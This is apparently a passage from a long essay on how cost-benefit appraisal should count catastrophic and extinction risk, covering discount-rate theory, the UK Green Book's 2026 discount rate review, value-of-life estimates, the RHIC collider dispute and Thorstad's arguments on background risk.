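The standard planner in economic models adds up the welfare of each year and gives later years less weight because of pure time preference. A second kind of planner has no pure time preference but dislikes risk to the total welfare of all generations. If every year is equally good, this planner would rather have a civilisation that is certain to last 500 years than an even chance of 1,000 years or none. Because society might not survive, this planner also prefers to have some welfare early, and so discounts the future too.

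If the hazard is fixed, the two planners can use exactly the same discount rate and settle on the same long-run levels of saving and consumption. Nobody could tell them apart by watching an economy in that state. They disagree once policy can change the hazard. For both, the value of reducing it depends on the whole remaining future, but the planner with no time preference puts a higher value on that future. When the hazard and consumption are constant and the discount rates match, the ratio between the amounts they would pay for a small reduction in risk is

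1 + (pure time preference of the standard planner / hazard rate)

With a pure time preference of 1.5% and a hazard of 0.1% a year, the cautious planner would pay 16 times as much as the standard planner. In a climate simulation, Bommier and colleagues found that switching from the standard planner to the cautious one changed policy about as much as making the hazard 100 times larger.

They don't argue that the cautious planner is right, and they note a dispute over the ethics of such preferences. But their result is another reason not to include a risk that a policy itself creates in the discount rate, because the two planners would agree about a road or a school and still disagree enormously about a policy that endangers everyone.

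### How a higher hazard can weaken caution

A hazard that depends on policy does not always justify more caution than no hazard would. Tsur and Zemel (2015), in *The management of fragile resources*, describe two conflicting effects. People who can reduce a hazard have a reason to be more careful, but a higher hazard also makes them more impatient, because they are less likely to see the results of any sacrifice they make today. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how much the hazard responds to their behaviour, compared with the sum of the discount rate and the hazard.

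The effect of impatience appears in the worked example if society already faces a background risk of, say, 2% a year on top of the 2% discount rate. Society's future is then worth only 100/0.04, or 2,500 units. The policy that adds a hazard of 0.2% now just breaks even, because 105/0.042 is also 2,500. A society that expects to perish soon has less future to protect, so it can accept more risk for the same benefit. But this would be poor reasoning if the background risk were likely to fall or if society could reduce it.

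The same effect can lead to a surprising recommendation in pollution models. In *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, de Zeeuw and Zemel compared a catastrophe that destroys everything with one that leaves society intact but makes pollution permanently more harmful. In their model, production brings benefits but adds to a stock of pollution, which does damage every year and slowly decays.

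With a total loss and a fixed hazard, the best policy allows more pollution than it would without the risk. The hazard is then a background risk that only raises the discount rate, so society has less reason to give up production today for a cleaner future that may never arrive. If pollution also increases the hazard, the risk could justify either more or less pollution, as in Clarke and Reed's earlier work. With a partial loss, the risk justifies less pollution whether or not the hazard is fixed.

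Putting some illustrative numbers into the equations of de Zeeuw and Zemel shows the pattern. Suppose the discount rate is 2%, pollution decays by 5% a year, and the partial catastrophe makes any given amount of pollution four times as harmful. With no risk of catastrophe, the best long-run level of pollution is 15.6 units. With a risk, it is:

| Hazard | Total loss | Partial loss |
|---|---|---|
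| Fixed at 1% a year | 16.0 | 14.6 |
| Proportional to pollution, reaching 1% a year at 15.6 units | 14.4 | 13.8 |

In this case, if the catastrophe would be a total loss, making the hazard depend on pollution reverses the recommendation, though a weaker link between pollution and the hazard might not. If the hazard is 1% a year when pollution stands at 15.6 units, the risk justifies reducing pollution at all only if each further unit adds at least about 0.02 percentage points to the hazard.

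The two kinds of loss lead to different results because only a partial catastrophe leaves survivors who have to live with the pollution. The pollution they inherit harms them more than it harmed earlier generations, so cleaning up is useful whether or not the catastrophe happens. After a total loss, nobody is left to benefit from a cleaner environment. A polluted world is also worth less than a clean one, so the more pollution there is, the less value a total loss would destroy.

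A model with a very severe partial loss behaves differently from one with a total loss. As the damage from pollution after the catastrophe grows without limit, the best level of pollution falls towards zero. But if the catastrophe sets all future welfare to zero, a fixed hazard raises the best level of pollution. The total-loss model can even imply that a sufficiently polluted world has negative value, so destroying it would be an improvement. De Zeeuw and Zemel therefore advise caution when basing policy on total-loss models, although they are simpler to solve.

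These results are consistent with the full-cost treatment. Comparing whole futures correctly tends to favor more pollution when nobody in the model can change the hazard. A planner who can change it should still count any hazard that extra pollution adds as a cost of polluting. The models do rule out the simpler claim that any risk of catastrophe, whatever its source and consequences, is a reason to be more careful about everything.

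### Charging for disasters that leave survivors

If a disaster would cause only a partial loss, the government must also decide what to charge after it happens. Palokangas (2025), in *Optimal Green Shift, R&D-Generated Growth, and the Risk of Environmental Disaster*, models a disaster that can happen only once and permanently lowers people's welfare at any given level of consumption. The best tax on carbon energy has two parts. One is a precautionary charge for adding to the risk of the disaster, which ends when the disaster happens. The other covers the rest of the harm from pollution and continues afterwards. To set the tax, a government would need scientific estimates of how quickly nature absorbs pollution, how severe the disaster would be, and how much each unit of pollution adds to its probability.

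If disasters can recur, the precautionary charge has to continue too. In *Coping with multiple catastrophic threats*, Tsur and Zemel (2016) begin with a single type of disaster that can happen repeatedly, each time permanently reducing the value people get from consumption. They derive exact conditions under which society should eventually eliminate the hazard, reduce it, or leave it alone.

Suppose each disaster halves the value of consumption, the discount rate is 2%, pollution decays by 3% a year, and ending all emissions would cost 10% of income. Their conditions then imply that society should ignore the hazard if unrestricted pollution would bring it to less than about 0.27% a year, cut emissions partly if it would bring it to between 0.27% and about 0.37%, and eventually eliminate the hazard if it would bring it any higher. The range is narrow, so a modest error in estimating the hazard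 could change the recommendation from doing nothing to giving up a tenth of income.

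## How governments treat catastrophic risk in appraisal

British officials have allowed for catastrophe in their discount rate since 2003. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) is their guide to comparing the costs, benefits and risks of public projects. Departments must follow it for proposals that involve significant public spending, and should also use it to appraise regulations. Until October 2026 the standard rate was 3.5% a year. The Treasury built it from the Ramsey rule, with 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for economic growth and 1%, labelled L, for catastrophic risk.

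L substantially reduced the value given to future benefits. A benefit 30 years away kept about 36% of its value at 3.5%, but would have kept 48% at 2.5%, the rate without L. Effects on health and life were discounted at 1.5%. The Treasury left out the growth term for these effects because it reasoned that an extra year of life does people as much good when they are richer. L made up two thirds of the 1.5% rate, so saving a life in 30 years' time counted for 64% as much as saving one now, compared with 86% under pure time preference alone.

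### What L was meant to cover

In 2003 HM Treasury stopped basing its discount rate on the return money would earn in the private sector and adopted the Ramsey approach. The Treasury defined catastrophe risk as the chance of an event so devastating that it would wipe out a policy's returns, or at least change them radically and unpredictably. Its examples included obsolescence, natural disasters and major wars.

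By 2018 the Treasury described L as an allowance for unpredictable risks that appraisals do not normally include. Its examples were sudden technological obsolescence and natural disasters "not directly connected to the appraisal". It also mentioned a small premium for the tendency of projects' benefits to rise and fall with national income. The Treasury's February 2026 discounting guidance kept this description but dropped obsolescence from the examples.

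A catastrophe can go in the discount rate only if no option changes its risk, and the words "not directly connected" bring L close to that condition. An earthquake that might destroy a new railway meets it, but the chance that a new dam will burst and flood the valley below does not, so an official has to count that risk separately. The 2003 definition had no such limit, so an official could have read it as covering disasters that the project itself caused. The later wording limits L only through an example, and the Treasury never stated the limit as a rule.

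L also covers more than the risk of human extinction. In the same guidance, the Treasury said its rate might not suit foreign aid, partly because catastrophic risk can differ significantly between countries. The risk of war or an earthquake can vary like this, but the risk of human extinction is the same for everyone.

The 1% figure came from four estimates. Three used individuals' death rates, which are not a reason to discount benefits to a society that outlives its members. The fourth used a perceived risk of human extinction. As an annual extinction risk, 1% is ten times the figure in Stern's climate review. Freeman and Groom conclude that anyone who defends the 1% figure must believe either that extinction is imminent or that individual deaths belong in a social discount rate.

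### How the 2026 review took L apart

The Treasury commissioned Freeman and Groom's review after complaints that the Green Book dealt poorly with projects meant to transform a region or the economy. They recommend treating each of the effects that L combined separately:

| Effect | Where Freeman and Groom would count it |
|---|---|
| Obsolescence | In the project's expected benefits |
| Individual deaths | Nowhere in the discount rate |
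| Rare disasters that affect all of society | In the risk-free rate, which they lower by 0.5 percentage points |
| Systematic risk | In a separate risk premium, normally 1% |

Obsolescence shows why applying the same allowance to every project works badly. If a hospital scanner has a 5% chance each year of becoming obsolete, the chance that it is still useful after ten years is about 60%, so a benefit of £1 million in that year has an expected value of about £600,000. An allowance of 1% a year would deduct only about £95,000, and the same amount from an equal benefit of a footbridge that no invention is likely to replace.

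Rare disasters affect the risk-free rate, which applies to benefits that are certain. Extinction would raise this rate, while a disaster that left poor survivors would lower it, and Freeman and Groom judge that on balance the rate should fall. They keep pure time preference at 0.5%, raise the elasticity of marginal utility to 1.25 and cut expected growth to 1.5%. With the deduction for disasters, the formula gives

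0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%

They recommend 2%, partly because inflation-protected government bonds yield about that much. The formula has no separate term for extinction, so a reader cannot tell what probability of extinction, if any, the 0.5% includes.

The new L is a premium for systematic risk. A new airport terminal, for example, is busiest when the economy is doing well, so its benefits tend to come when people need them least. Freeman and Groom's welfare model supports a premium of about 0.5% for an average public project. Their estimate from financial markets is 1.9%. Shares return about 5% a year more than safe bonds in Britain, and the benefits of public projects vary with the market only 0.4 to 0.5 times as much as shares do. Other governments with comparable systems mostly use premiums between zero and 2%. Freeman and Groom settled on 1% from this range, which matches the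 Treasury's existing figure.

So L keeps its size but no longer represents the probability of a catastrophe. For projects that protect society in a disaster, the review sets L at −0.5%, which can't be a probability because it is negative.

The surveyed experts disagreed widely about L. The median answer was 0.85% among 60 respondents outside government and 0.01% among eight inside it, although some people may have typed 0.01 when they meant 1%. One respondent wanted at least 6% and another less than 1%. The answers varied so much that the 1% is better described as a compromise than as a measurement.

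The main recommendations are:

- a standard rate of 3% for the first 30 years, falling to 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% for years 76 to 125;
- a rate of 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, such as pandemic preparedness and defences against the largest terrorist attacks, falling to 1% and then 0.75% over the same periods;
- explicit welfare analysis for transformational projects and for effects more than 125 years away. Instead of applying a ready-made rate, officials would model how the project changes people's welfare.

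The review would also abolish the separate health rate. Officials would convert health effects into money, using a value that rises as people grow richer, and discount them like everything else. The 1.5% rate for protective projects is therefore new and has a different purpose, although it equals the old health rate.

The Treasury published its response to the Green Book discount rate review on 28 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026), and updated the Green Book the same day. The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed in the Budget that the standard discount rate would fall from 3.5% to 3%. Ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, as the University of York (2026) reported, and promised to review the rate every five years.

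The new 3% rate is no evidence that the Treasury has accepted the new justification for L, or the 1.5% rate that depends on it. Freeman and Groom reach 3% by adding a 1% risk premium to a risk-free rate of 2%. But the old formula also gives 3% if growth falls from 2% to 1.5% and everything else, including the 1% for catastrophe, stays the same.

### Adjusting the benefits or the rate

An analyst can allow for systematic risk in two ways. One is to discount the expected benefit at a rate that includes a risk premium. The other is to replace the expected benefit with its certainty equivalent, the certain benefit judged as good as the risky one, and discount that at the risk-free rate. Freeman and Groom point out that any adjustment to the rate has a matching adjustment to the benefits. For a benefit in year t, the two methods agree if

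certainty equivalent = expected benefit × [(1 + risk-free rate) / (1 + risk-free rate + risk premium)]^t

Suppose a project has an expected benefit of £100 million in 30 years, the risk-free rate is 2% and the project's risk premium is 1%. Its certainty equivalent is about £75 million. Discounting that amount at 2%, or the expected benefit at 3%, gives a present value of £41 million. If the project instead protects people in a disaster and its premium is −0.5%, the certainty equivalent is £116 million and the present value is £64 million. The certainty equivalent is then higher than the expected benefit because the money arrives when people need it most.

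With a constant premium, the deduction for risk grows steadily with time, from 1% in the first year to 25% in the thirtieth. That may suit an ordinary road, but it suits a project much less well if most of the uncertainty is whether the technology works at all, because people will learn the answer early. Certainty equivalents let an analyst choose a different deduction for each year and each kind of cost or benefit, but someone has to estimate how every item varies with national income. Freeman and Groom found little good evidence on this for British public projects, which is one reason they recommend a single premium for most of them.

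The US government briefly preferred to convert uncertain effects into certainty equivalents before discounting them. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) favoured this approach in its November 2023 revisions of Circular A-4, its guide to appraising regulations, and Circular A-94, which covers federal spending. For agencies that adjusted the discount rate instead, A-94 gave a premium of 1.1%. OMB's economists calculated this by multiplying a market risk premium of 2.5% by 0.45, their estimate of how strongly the benefits of government investment move with the market.

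In January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which directed OMB to revoke the 2023 version of Circular A-4 and reinstate the one from 2003. That brought back two standard discount rates for regulations, 3% and 7%. The lower rate reflects the return on long-term government debt, and the higher one reflects the average pre-tax return on private capital. A billion dollars of damage a century from now has a present value of $52 million at 3% and about $1.2 million at 7%.

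In 2003, OMB attributed the gap between returns on private capital and government bonds mainly to taxes on capital. Freeman and Groom object that much of the gap reflects risk, since private businesses are far riskier than government bonds. If they are right, an agency that uses 7% discounts every regulation as if it were as risky as an average business, even a regulation whose benefits come in a disaster. At that rate, the protective project's expected benefit of £100 million in 30 years would be worth £13 million today, compared with £64 million at the 1.5% recommended in Britain.

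Canada and Australia also use 7% as their main rate, reasoning that public projects should earn the same return as private ones. Norway uses about 4%, which includes a modest risk premium, and Germany's federal rate includes none. These differences concern ordinary economic risk. Neither changing the premium nor converting a project's own benefits into certainty equivalents accounts for the cost of a catastrophe that the project might cause.

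### Appraising a project that adds extinction risk

Suppose a project would bring Britain £1 billion a year for 30 years, and each year of operation would add a 1 in 50,000 chance of human extinction. At the new standard discount rate of 3%, the benefits have a present value of £19.6 billion. An official who added the extinction risk to the discount rate would use 3.002%, which would lower that value by about £5 million.

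The full-cost treatment gives a very different answer. The calculation assumes that British consumption stays at £2 trillion a year, and it leaves out any losses abroad or after year 125. The added chance that society has perished rises to 0.06% by year 30 and stays there. Multiplying that chance by £2 trillion in each year, discounting at the review's standard rates and adding up the results gives an expected loss of about £28.6 billion, so the project should not go ahead.

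In principle, the Green Book should lead an official to the second calculation. The Treasury asks officials to assess a project's costs, benefits and risks, and the February 2026 description of L excludes disasters connected to the appraisal. Freeman and Groom's recommendations also support the second calculation. They want the discount rate to account only for timing and systematic risk, with other effects counted in expected benefits and costs. Under that approach, an added chance of extinction is an expected cost.

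But an official who accepted this would still have to put a monetary value on extinction, and that value depends heavily on choices other than the discount rate. If consumption grew by 1.5% a year, the expected loss in the example would be about £63 billion instead of £28.6 billion. Continuing past year 125 at the last standard rate would raise it to about £109 billion. The review sensibly recommends explicit welfare analysis for such distant effects, but it gives no value for the survival of society that departments could share. An official under time pressure might well describe the risk in the text and leave it out of the total.

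Freeman and Groom would also stop testing results at different discount rates. Under the February 2026 guidance, officials had to repeat any appraisal that looked more than 50 years ahead with pure time preference set to zero. The review would instead have them report undiscounted costs and benefits for each year, so that ministers can consider fairness between generations separately. This would show a large loss in the distant future only if the appraisal already included it.

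The review lets the Treasury approve a special risk premium for a project if there is good evidence for one, but a higher premium for a dangerous project would not solve the problem. It would raise the discount rate, which makes future damage look smaller along with future benefits. An expected loss of £1 billion in 30 years has a present value of £412 million at 3% but only £174 million at 6%.

For a disaster with survivors, the adjustment should go the other way. The reasoning behind the low rate for protective projects also implies a low rate for damage a project would do in a disaster, because the loss would fall on people who had become poor. At 1.5%, the £1 billion loss has a present value of £640 million. An official could apply that rate to the disaster losses and 3% to the ordinary benefits, or convert both into certainty equivalents. The recommended rate schedule covers projects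 that protect society but not those that endanger it.

The 1.5% rate has limited use for appraising measures that prevent extinction. The review's argument for a low rate is based on measures such as a vaccine stockpile, which helps people during a pandemic, when many of them are worse off than usual. A system that deflects an asteroid mostly benefits people who go on living ordinary lives. They are no poorer than they would have been without the threat, so the argument does not apply to them. An official appraising the system should instead count the whole future that it makes more likely.

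Explicit welfare analysis would be the right method for a project that adds extinction risk, because it can compare whole futures. Freeman and Groom note that transformational projects may change the economy's growth rate, but they do not mention projects that change society's chance of survival. When discussing the environment, they suggest handling irreversible outcomes, including extinction, by valuing the option to wait and learn more.

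A small project could escape this scrutiny. For example, a laboratory working on dangerous pathogens might cost £20 million a year and have a 1 in 10 million chance each year of causing human extinction. On the assumptions that gave £28.6 billion, without growth, each year of operation carries an expected loss of about £7 million, or a third of the laboratory's budget. Under the Green Book, officials should match the effort they put into an appraisal to a proposal's risk as well as its cost, so they would have grounds to examine the laboratory closely. But they would first have to identify the danger, and they would have no reason to look for it based on the budget alone.

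## What the full cost of a catastrophe includes

The more a catastrophe would destroy, the less risk of it a policy's benefits can justify. Suppose a policy adds a 1-in-1,000 chance that all 8.2 billion people now alive will die. The expected number of deaths is 8.2 million, but the full cost also depends on the value assigned to each life and on whether the analysis counts people who would otherwise be born later.

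Extinction would cause three kinds of loss. People now alive would lose their lives, they would lose everything they would have gone on to consume, and later generations would never exist. To compare these losses, assume that people now alive have 40 years left on average, consume $10,000 a year each and value their own lives at $1 million each. Assume also that the population would otherwise stay constant and that everyone would live to 80, which requires 102.5 million births a year. Without discounting, the expected cost of the 1-in-1,000 risk is:

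| Losses counted | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Future consumption of people now alive | $3.3 trillion |
| Full value of their lives, including consumption | $8.2 trillion |
| Their lives and those of everyone born in the next 100 years | $18 trillion |
| Their lives and those of everyone born in the next 1,000 years | $111 trillion |

The value people put on staying alive already includes what they expect to consume, so adding $3.3 trillion to $8.2 trillion would count the same loss twice. When a disaster leaves survivors, however, the total should include both the lives lost and the survivors' lost income. In the lecture on human extinction published on the Australian Treasury's website, Leigh cites work by the economists Martin and Pindyck showing that the cost of a disaster can far exceed the lost consumption once lost lives are counted.

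Future generations can account for most of the total cost or fairly little of it. Counted over 1,000 years, they make up more than 90% of the loss. But at a discount rate of 2%, everyone who would ever be born adds only $5.1 trillion, less than the value of the people alive today.

### The value of a statistical life

Governments base the value of a life on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call that $11.8 million the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives it as the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. US agencies rely mainly on how much extra pay workers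 get for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to use surveys.

The figure is not a price at which anyone would agree to die, and it becomes unreliable as the risk grows. It implies that each person would pay $11,800 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 risk, which many people could afford. But it also implies that Americans would together pay about $390 trillion to avoid a 10% chance of extinction, which they could not do because that is more than ten years of the country's economic output.

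Even a small risk of extinction is different from an equally small risk of one's own death. A worker who accepts extra pay for a dangerous job assumes that family, friends and country will carry on. Extinction would also kill the worker's children and end every project the worker hoped would continue after their own death, and wage data don't show how much people would pay to prevent that. However, people may pay for safety partly to spare their families grief and poverty, which would not follow if nobody survived. The value of a life estimated from wages is probably too low for extinction, but nobody has measured by how much.

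It also comes entirely from living people. Leigh observed that future people have no market in which to show what they would pay to exist. An analyst who values their lives at $1 million each, as in the table, is making a moral judgement.

### What the lives of present people would justify

Shulman and Thornley ask how much the US government should spend on preventing catastrophes if it counts only American lives. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they take most of their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord: over the next century, 10% for a catastrophe from AI, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is

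1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17%

or about 1.85% per decade. Killing 5 billion out of at most 9 billion people means killing at least five in nine. If everyone faces the same danger, an American has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% as if the whole benefit arrived at the end of the decade. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already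 alive, so the package is worth $517 billion to them alone.

These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 points more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit exceeds $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

The same numbers apply to a policy that creates risk. If it raised the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over the decade, its cost under the cautious version of the calculation would include $517 billion for the danger to living Americans, before counting people abroad or not yet born.

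The weakest part of the argument is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours, and say it is plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They do not derive the number from the individual measures. If only living Americans count, the package needs a reduction of about 0.08 points to break even on the cautious assumptions, so it would fail if the true effect were half what they assume. With that smaller effect, it would still pass at $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate.

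The risk estimates are also uncertain, because nothing has ever killed 5 billion people. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative, and mention that machine learning researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different forecasts when the questions were worded slightly differently. They reply that their argument often holds as long as the risk is above some low threshold. For pandemics, they can make the case without relying on unprecedented events. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than their pandemic measures would cost.

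Another objection is that $7 million is too much for a life. American health researchers often judge treatments against a threshold of $50,000 per year of healthy life. At $100,000 per healthy year, the package is worth about $412 billion, barely more than it costs, and at $50,000 it fails the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley answer that the lower threshold dates from the mid-1990s and hasn't kept up with inflation or incomes, and that many of the individual measures would pass even at $50,000.

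Leigh also cites a model by the economist Charles Jones, which supports a similar conclusion. In some versions of the model, spending 1% of GDP a year on reducing existential risk from AI is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing. In the main version with selfish people, the share worth spending is above 8%.

### The particle-collider dispute

In 1999, physicists had to decide what chance of destroying the Earth was small enough to accept. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, was going to collide gold nuclei. Some people feared that the collisions would produce a negatively charged "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that might absorb one nucleus after another until it consumed the planet.

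Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this could not happen. Two groups also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays cause similar collisions. Busza and colleagues reasoned from the Moon's survival for 4.5 billion years, and Dar and colleagues from how often astronomers see stars explode. Dar's group concluded that the chance of ten years of experiments quickly destroying the Earth was less than 2 in 100 million, and called this bound "safe and stringent".

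Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied each group's bound on the risk by the world's population, then about 6 billion. The bound from Dar's group allows up to 120 expected deaths. On its most cautious assumptions, Busza's group could only show that the risk was below about 1 in 100,000, which allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. (The journal version of Kent's paper mistakenly doubled the second probability, and Kent corrected it in 2015.) With today's population, the figures would be 164 and 82,000.

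Kent doubted that any government would approve a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. A 2-in-100-million chance of killing 6 billion people, which averages 120 deaths, is at least as bad if we assume that many deaths together are at least as bad as the same number separately, and that society should not prefer a gamble to its average result. The leader of the panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But without some such multiplication, a tiny chance of killing everyone looks no worse than an equally tiny chance of killing one person.

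The figure of 120 expected deaths is an upper limit. Kent stressed that the true risk could be zero, and would be if current theory is right. Kent's test for a bound is whether we would still go ahead if the risk were exactly that large, whereas an official using the full-cost treatment would want a best estimate. If the theoretical arguments left only a 1-in-1,000 chance that dangerous strangelets were possible, and the bound still held in that case, the expected deaths would be at most 0.12. Kent warned that combining the theoretical arguments with the bounds needs care, because the bounds also rely on theory.

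The scientists' early statements show how easily people can misjudge small probabilities. Dar's group wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Their bound gives a cumulative hazard of 1 over that time, which allows a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The first version of the paper by Busza's group said a bound of roughly 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The group removed such remarks after Kent criticised them, and said it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. By then, as Kent understood it, the US government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the original version.

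Kent also compared the bounds with British rules on radioactive waste, which limit the risk of an accident that would typically kill about five people to one in a million a year. Applying the same standard to an accident that would kill everyone on Earth would require a risk far below 1 in 10^15 a year. This standard leaves out the benefits of research, and Kent accepted that a cost-benefit analysis might allow more risk. At $11.8 million per life, for example, 120 expected deaths would cost about $1.4 billion, and 60,000 would cost about $700 billion. A collider's benefits might justify the first amount, but it is hard to see how they could justify the second.

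### People who would otherwise be born

Kent's strictest figure also includes future generations. If the population stays at 10 billion, people live for 100 years each, and humanity lasts another billion years, 10^17 people have yet to be born. Counting them lowers the acceptable risk by a further factor of 10 million, to far below 1 in 10^22 a year.

A person-affecting standard counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills the living, but the future lives it prevents add nothing to the cost, because nobody suffers by never being born. An impersonal standard also counts the lives of people who may come to exist. Leigh finds it hard to believe that extra lives worth living have no moral value, and points out that people already talk about being good ancestors.

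Kent suggests that readers can discover their own view by asking whether it would be far worse if everyone died than if almost everyone did. The number of immediate deaths is nearly the same in both cases, so most of the difference must lie in what comes afterwards. Shulman and Thornley report a survey in which 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when the researchers told them to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. Because the answers vary so much with what people are asked to consider, a government could not simply use an opinion poll to determine the value of future generations.

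Other positions fall between the two standards. *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2020) compares climate policies using "number-dampened" measures, which multiply average welfare by an amount that can rise more slowly than the population. Suppose everyone who ever lives is equally well off, and extinction now would reduce their number from 200 billion to 100 billion. Extinction would then halve total welfare and leave average welfare unchanged. A measure that multiplies average welfare by the square root of the population would fall by 29%.

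In one climate model, the risk of extinction affects the choice of policy more than ordinary climate damage does, and a preference for large populations favours the most ambitious policy. A low aversion to inequality between generations usually does too. Greater aversion reduces the weight given both to a sacrifice by the present generation and to a lower risk of extinction, and which effect is stronger depends on the case.

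Discounting can remove future people from the calculation almost as completely as a person-affecting standard. Leigh notes that a 5% rate applied to lives would make Christopher Columbus worth more than all 8 billion people alive today. But giving future lives full weight could justify enormous sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and Shulman and Thornley argue that voters would reject those sacrifices. Shulman and Thornley would instead value future generations by how much living citizens are willing to pay to protect them. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation.

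Counting animals complicates the total further. Leigh cites the philosopher Gary O'Brien's argument that most wild animals may suffer more than they flourish. If so, human survival could matter to them mainly because future people might be able to help them.

### How background risk limits the loss

Some people involved in the collider decisions discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction would be acceptable if it were smaller than the risk from asteroids, which is about one in a billion a year. Kent objected that one danger does not justify adding another. Everyone alive today will almost certainly die within 120 years, but that would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year.

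Background risk matters for a different reason: if humanity will probably die out soon anyway, an added risk destroys less. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same chance of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r

The future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk per century is 20%, but 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

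Now suppose a policy adds a 1-in-1,000 risk of extinction in this century only. If humanity survives the century, the combined value of this century and the future is v/r, so the policy's expected cost is 0.001 × v/r. That equals about six months of the world's welfare if the background risk is 20% per century, and a whole century's worth, or 200 times as much, if the background risk is 0.1%.

Thorstad uses this result against people who believe both that extinction risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. In the simple model, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of welfare, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. Lowering the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk starts higher.

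This argument mainly affects the count of future lives. Living people have an expected 40 years left, and a background extinction risk of 20% per century shortens that by only about 4%. But with 102.5 million births a year, the same risk limits the expected number of future people to about 46 billion, compared with 10 trillion if the risk is 0.1% per century. A policy that adds a 1-in-1,000 risk of extinction would therefore mean an expected loss of 46 million future lives at the 20% background risk and 10 billion at 0.1%. In both cases, it would also mean roughly 8 million expected deaths among people alive today.

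One reply is that risk may be high now but fall sharply if humanity survives the next few centuries, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. If a 20% risk lasts for two centuries and then drops to 0.1%, the loss from the policy's added risk is about 80 years of welfare instead of six months. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the loss is only about two years, because humanity would probably not survive that long.

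Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so far so soon. If new technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make the future worse. People who hope that humanity will grow wiser give little detail about how. An early version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model predicts that risk will fall as rich societies spend more on safety, but it treats consumption as the source of the danger. Thorstad points out that the most feared risks, from AI and engineered diseases, come from technology. Thorstad's article leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period by protecting humanity from other threats.

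*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to Thorstad, argues that building superintelligent AI could be a one-off risk, so treating it as a hazard that recurs every century exaggerates the long-run chance of extinction. The reply puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author answered that it was a subjective judgement.

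Even a small chance of lasting safety can account for most of the expected value of preventing extinction. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog argues that if there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance of surviving long enough to reach it, the value of preventing extinction falls only a hundredfold. That hardly matters if the future could hold 10^52 people. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes a similar point about a 1% chance of very high stakes.

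Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, replies that even a 1% probability for the time of perils hypothesis needs evidence. The versions that make the future most valuable claim that risk is very high today, will fall within a few centuries to a ten-thousandth of its present level or less, and will stay there for a million years or more. The chance that all of these strong claims are true could be far below 1%. Anyone can also invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as one in which future people must listen to Christmas carols forever. Chappell answers in the comments that such scenarios are far less credible than the time of perils, and that Thorstad had earlier called the case for that hypothesis only "inconclusive", which is not a reason to ignore it.

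Chappell is right that an unproven possibility still belongs in an expected value, but how much it adds depends on its probability, which Thorstad disputes. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk per century will fall from 20% to 0.01% after two centuries, and a 99% chance that it will stay at 20% forever. The expected loss from the policy's 1-in-1,000 risk is then about eight and a half years of the world's welfare. If the chance of the fall is 1 in 10,000 instead, the expected loss is about seven months, barely more than if the risk per century were certain to stay at 20%.

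## Weighing AI-driven growth against extinction risk

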